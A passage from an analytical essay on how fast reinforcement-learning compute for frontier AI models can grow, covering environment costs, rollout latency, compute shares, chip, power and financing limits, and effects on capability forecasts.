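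Developers can make some of these tasks automatically. A program or a language model can put a bug into working software, and the existing tests show whether the model being trained has fixed it. Starting from plain descriptions, Microsoft AI also generated 130,000 tasks in more than 150 simulated workplaces, such as a travel-booking service. Computers can produce very large numbers of these tasks, but the tasks only help if solving them teaches the model something that carries over to real work.

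Other tasks need people, and their price can exceed the cost of the compute. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies sell training environments, and that a copy of a website for an AI agent to practise on often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is modest for a large developer, and it can use them again for later models. The software tasks that cost more than $10,000 each are another matter. For a model with 35 billion active parameters, 128 attempts of 100,000 tokens at 3% utilisation take:

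12.8 million tokens × 8 × 35 billion ≈ 3.6e18 FLOP ≈ 33 chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that is less than $70. Even for a model ten times as large, the task would cost about 15 times as much as the compute for one pass. A developer that depends on tasks like this could spend more money on RL than on pretraining and still be far below parity in compute. With cheap automatic tasks, almost all the money would go to chips. The best ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute therefore depends partly on which skills the developer wants to teach.

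### How long the attempts take

RL also needs time, because the model has to learn from one set of attempts before it can make better ones. In the Microsoft AI figures that Lambert reproduces, the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes. If each training step had to wait for attempts of that length, 1,000 steps would take:

1,000 × 93 minutes = 93,000 minutes ≈ 65 days

A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take 1.8 years. The real delay would be longer, because a step can't finish until its slowest attempt does. If the slowest attempt took six hours, as it sometimes did for Beam, 1,000 steps would take 250 days. Updating the model adds more time, but this should be only a small share of each step when attempts last for hours.

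More chips let developers run more attempts at once, but they don't remove the delay within each attempt, because the model still has to generate its tokens in order and wait for the software it is testing.

Developers get around the limit by overlapping the steps, as Reflection did with Beam, so that some chips keep generating attempts while others train on finished ones. The training chips send an updated model to the generating chips every few steps, so a long attempt may have started under an older version. Microsoft AI sends an update after every five training steps and discards an attempt if the model that generated it is more than eight updates old. Training can therefore move ahead by 40 steps while an attempt is running. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,096 chips to generate attempts and 768 to train on them.

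With this kind of overlap, the shortest possible run is roughly:

time = number of steps × length of an attempt ÷ number of steps it may lag behind

| Steps an attempt may lag behind | 1,000 steps, 93-minute attempts | 1,000 steps, six-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly sequential | 65 days | 250 days |
| 8 | 8 days | 31 days |
| 40 | 1.6 days | 6 days |

These are minimums, since the developer also needs enough chips to write the attempts and process them at that speed. Too much overlap also makes learning worse, because the attempts are out of date. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that a lag of up to 8 steps worked best in its experiments. Microsoft AI allowed a longer lag but reduced the size of each update by 10% for longer attempts. The hardest problems usually take the longest, so their attempts are the most out of date, and a strict limit on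 lag would discard the attempts most useful for training.

Better software can also shorten each step. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training steps ran six times faster than three months earlier at the same batch size. Its model often takes tens or hundreds of turns on a task, so the speedup applies to the long attempts that cause the problem.

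Time limits the number of steps more than it limits total RL compute, because a developer with more chips can make each step larger. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, training with larger batches was slower to improve performance at first but reached a higher ceiling, so the extra compute wasn't wasted. But larger batches use up tasks faster. Microsoft AI trains on at most 12,000 attempts per step, or about 94 problems with 128 attempts each. At that rate, its 265,617 software tasks would last about 2,800 steps. With batches ten times as large, they would last about 280.

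## How fast reinforcement learning compute can grow after it catches up

Good tasks and fast software only help a developer use the compute it has. RL compute is part of total training compute, so it is the product of two numbers:

RL compute = total training compute × RL's share of the total

Their growth multiplies in the same way:

growth of RL compute = growth of the total × growth of the share

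RL's share of training compute can grow very fast at first, but it can't pass 100%. If total compute is fixed, raising the share from 1% to 50% multiplies RL compute by 50, a gain that can't be repeated. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.8, and going from 90% to 100% by about 1.1. After that, RL compute grows exactly as fast as the total.

xAI's step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 shows how the two factors combine. If the bars on xAI's slide are to scale, RL's share rose from 9% to 50%, a factor of 5.5, and total training compute rose 1.8-fold. Together they made RL ten times larger. xAI can't repeat this for its next model in the same way. Even if it gave all its training compute to RL, the share would only double, and the total would have to grow fivefold to supply the rest.

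The 2025 extrapolation of tenfold growth every four months is equivalent to 1,000-fold growth a year. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, RL's share of it must grow 250-fold a year to keep that pace. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 50% in about eight and a half months. By then RL compute would have grown about 130-fold, with growth in total compute accounting for only a factor of 2.7.

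The wait for a tenfold increase after parity is:

months = 12 × log10(10 ÷ growth of the share) ÷ log10(yearly growth of the total)

| Total grows each year | Share stays at 50% | Share rises to 90% | Share falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 22 months | 37 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 13 months | 21 months |

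A developer that freezes its pretraining compute and puts all its growth into RL ends up close to the 90% column, but only for the first tenfold increase in RL compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase takes 19 months.

### Runs, chips and dollars

Estimates of how fast total training compute grows depend on what each source measures. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold a year is for the largest individual training runs since 2020. Part of that growth comes from runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, which probably can't last. Without it, compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 22 months instead of 17.

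A developer's chip stock indicates how much compute it could use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing about fourfold each year. OpenAI has disclosed only its data centres' power capacity, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

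In November 2026, Josh You estimated that spending on compute, a third measure of growth, was increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Threefold growth in spending is compatible with fourfold growth in chips, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But chip rental prices rose in 2026, so the same growth in spending may have bought less additional compute than usual.

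| What is growing | Growth a year | Months per tenfold increase in RL at a constant share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 17 |
| OpenAI's chip stock, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 20 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 20 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 25 |
| World's stock of AI chips, 2025 | 3-fold | 25 |
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 30 |

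The figure for the world's stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the figure for new capacity comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

None of these is quite the right quantity for RL, because developers also use their chips for pretraining and for serving customers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 74% of its cloud bill on research. In 2025, it split its compute about evenly between research and customers. If those shares also held for its chips at the end of each year, OpenAI's compute for research and training grew only about threefold in 2025, while its chip stock grew 4.5-fold.

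### GPT-5 and the largest runs

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, at 5e26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would be about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026.

OpenAI had trained each new numbered GPT with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Part of its explanation is that most language models had used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a developer could triple post-training compute and raise the total by only 2%. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

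The new methods let OpenAI make a better model with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied them to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the training data to do so. A larger model takes longer to attempt each task, which slows both the final RL run and the experiments needed to prepare it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

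OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 1e27 FLOP, which the article puts at a hundred times GPT-4's scale, would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. Josh You says that using half the chips for one run "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. To scale up a hundredfold every two years, compute must grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. To do so every three years, it must grow almost fivefold each year, which is ambitious but might be feasible.

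Both explanations are probably right, and both suggest that later models will need more training compute. A shortage of chips eases as new data centres open, and the gains that post-training can deliver with little compute run out as developers scale it up. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models but hasn't disclosed how much compute they took.

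It is unclear whether any run has passed Grok 4. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3e27 for Mythos 5. Both figures are guesses based on the chips available, and even 1.3e27 is about a quarter of what the fivefold trend implies for December 2026.

The most recent disclosure, from Anthropic, also suggests that guesses like these tend to be too high. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth and expected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov lowered several estimates in a reply to backslashN about Anthropic's statement. The estimate for a larger pretraining run, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, fell from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27.

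That revision is smaller than it looks, because the new figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the old one assumes 8-bit. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so the two runs would take about the same time on the same number of those chips, despite the fourfold difference in FLOP.

The 2025 projection treated the largest run as a ceiling for RL, but the largest run also reflects what developers choose to do. If they stop making larger runs while their chip stocks keep growing, the ceiling set by chips moves above the recorded frontier. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 gives an idea of the gap. Suppose it had used half its chips, about 870,000, for a single run of 90 days:

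870,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 1e15 ≈ 6.8e27 FLOP at peak speed

- Pretraining at 35% utilisation: 2.4e27 FLOP
- RL at 10% utilisation: 6.8e26 FLOP
- RL at 3% utilisation: 2e26 FLOP

With the same chips, OpenAI could have pretrained a model with five times Grok 4's total compute, while its RL compute would have been between less than half and slightly more than Grok 4's total. If RL compute exceeded that of the largest earlier run, the run containing it would set a new record. The number of chips a developer can spare is therefore a better upper limit on RL compute than the previous record, and those chips allow far fewer FLOP of RL than of pretraining.

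### How far RL can outgrow the total

A developer can still make RL grow faster than its chip stock for a while by using its chips differently. The RL compute in a final training run is a product of several factors:

RL FLOP = all chip time × share for research and training × share of that for the final run × RL's share of the final run × peak speed × utilisation

The developer can raise each share, and utilisation, only up to a limit. The values in this table are illustrative. They start from roughly the levels estimated for leading developers and assume fairly large changes.

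| Change | From | To | One-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move chips from customers to research and training | 50% | 75% | 1.5× |
| Move research compute into the final run | 10% | 50% | 5× |
| Move the final run's chip time from pretraining to RL | 50% | 90% | 1.8× |
| Raise RL's utilisation | 3% | 10% | 3.3× |
| All four | | | 45× |

If the chip stock grows fourfold a year, a factor of 45 would sustain growth of tenfold every four months for only about eight months. A developer that changed only its customers' share and its utilisation would gain a factor of 5, enough for three and a half months at that rate.

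**Customers.** If customers pay enough, a developer can afford to use a smaller share of its chips to serve them. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. At $50 million, each megawatt serving customers would pay for itself and for another two to four megawatts of research and training. Dylan Patel says the leading developers are already shifting compute from serving customers to research and training, so some of the 1.5-fold gain may already be in use.

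Final runs take only about a tenth of research compute, so the largest potential gain comes from moving compute to them from experiments. This gain may also be the hardest to get. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. With fewer experiments, the final run could be larger but worse. Moving compute from RL experiments to a final RL run also wouldn't change the company's total RL compute, which includes both.

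**Pretraining.** A developer already at parity can gain little more RL compute by taking it from pretraining, and doing so may mean giving up a better base model, which would let RL achieve more. Developers that are further behind can gain more. If Grok 4's RL used 20% to 30% as many FLOP as its pretraining, it made up 17% to 23% of the total and could grow about four- to sixfold by taking the rest. For DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training used a little over 10% as much compute as pretraining, so the limit is about elevenfold.

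Better software and larger racks raise utilisation, which adds FLOP without adding chips. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic also helps if the model still trains well at the lower precision, because it about doubles peak speed on older chips.

### What could slow RL down

RL compute can also grow more slowly than total training compute. If a developer cuts RL's share from 50% to 30% over a year in which its training compute grows fourfold, RL compute grows only 2.4-fold. This could happen if developers return to larger pretraining runs. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in 2025 that pretraining would pick up again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 fits that view, although better methods could explain some of it.

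Customers compete for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. In the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla find that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Compute was already short in the spring. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic metered its customers' use during peak weekday hours and Google had limited free access to Gemini 3. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

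This seems to conflict with Dylan Patel's claim that developers are moving compute away from customers. Both can be true if developers ration access or raise prices so that each chip earns more. But a company that turns customers away to train its next model risks losing them to a competitor, which limits how much compute it can move to training.

Money could become a limit, though probably not immediately. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a company filing that lists more than $895 billion of future spending, about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. If spending grew fourfold a year from the current rate of about $40 billion a year, Anthropic would spend $448 billion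 by around autumn 2028. It can sign more contracts, but much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and those customers have made no long-term commitments.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders will cover the gap for now. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion:

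- $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of these chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
- About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if the company renting them for Anthropic stops paying.

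Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, so they were evidently willing to take on some of Anthropic's risk directly for more interest. The case that they would finance deals ten times as large is weaker, because the arrangement depends on a few suppliers with enough credit to support the debt. The largest cloud companies' finances are stretched too. Their capital spending was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

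Power is growing more slowly than chips. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chip efficiency keeps improving at the same rate as before, its total compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. RL compute would then take 23 months to grow tenfold if its share of the total stayed constant.

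The longest-lasting limit is the world's supply of chips, where the arithmetic of shares applies again:

a developer's chips = world's chips × the developer's share

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case in which they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's, because they already use most of it.

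At that point, fourfold annual growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated the whole economy. Dylan Patel expects spending of just over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028, or growth of about 1.4-fold a year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, new capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If RL compute eventually grew at that rate, it would take almost four years to increase tenfold.

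### Slower compute and slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what such a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. They measure ability by *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

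Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. If compute for experiments grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore reduces the growth of C directly and also slows the growth of A. If compute's growth rate halves, say from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

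Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in 2025. In those forecasts, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. AI agents would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

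Direct evidence supports only the half of the model that links time horizon to training compute when algorithms stay fixed. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where larger models use nearly the same algorithms as smaller ones, time horizon rises with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explains 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, although the line flattens somewhat at the top. This evidence can't show that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. The model assumes that compute, not the work of human or AI researchers, limits research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon measure, expects slower compute growth to have a milder effect, partly offset by more investment in algorithms.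 It also expects AI to speed up AI research once AI's time horizon reaches tens of hours.

The model doesn't distinguish RL from pretraining either. Its trend ends in 2025, after RL had grown from almost nothing into a substantial part of training. If that one-time shift produced some of the recent gains, time horizons could grow more slowly after RL catches up, even if total compute kept growing at the same pace.

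The assumption about algorithms makes a large difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of each FLOP by about 3.5 a year. If compute grows fourfold in a year, *effective compute*, which counts both the added compute and the better algorithms, grows about 14-fold.

| | Effective compute grows each year | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold | 14-fold | 10 |
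| Compute grows 2-fold, algorithms unaffected | 7-fold | 14 |
| Compute grows 2-fold, algorithms slow in proportion | 3.7-fold | 21 |

The 3.5-fold estimate covers training in general, and progress in RL methods could be faster or slower. Some algorithms also work better at larger scale, so slower growth in compute would reduce their benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 1e20 FLOP but fourfold at 1e25. Davidson thinks scale dependence would probably slow AI-driven research only slightly, given how companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress.

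Compute would keep growing for a while even if spending stopped growing. Epoch AI points out that constant spending would keep adding to the world's chip stock for years and that chips would keep improving. It also notes that developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Growth in capabilities had shown no sign of slowing by late 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from the same month scored well above Fable 5.2. Growth in RL compute may not have slowed yet, or better algorithms may have made up for the slowdown.
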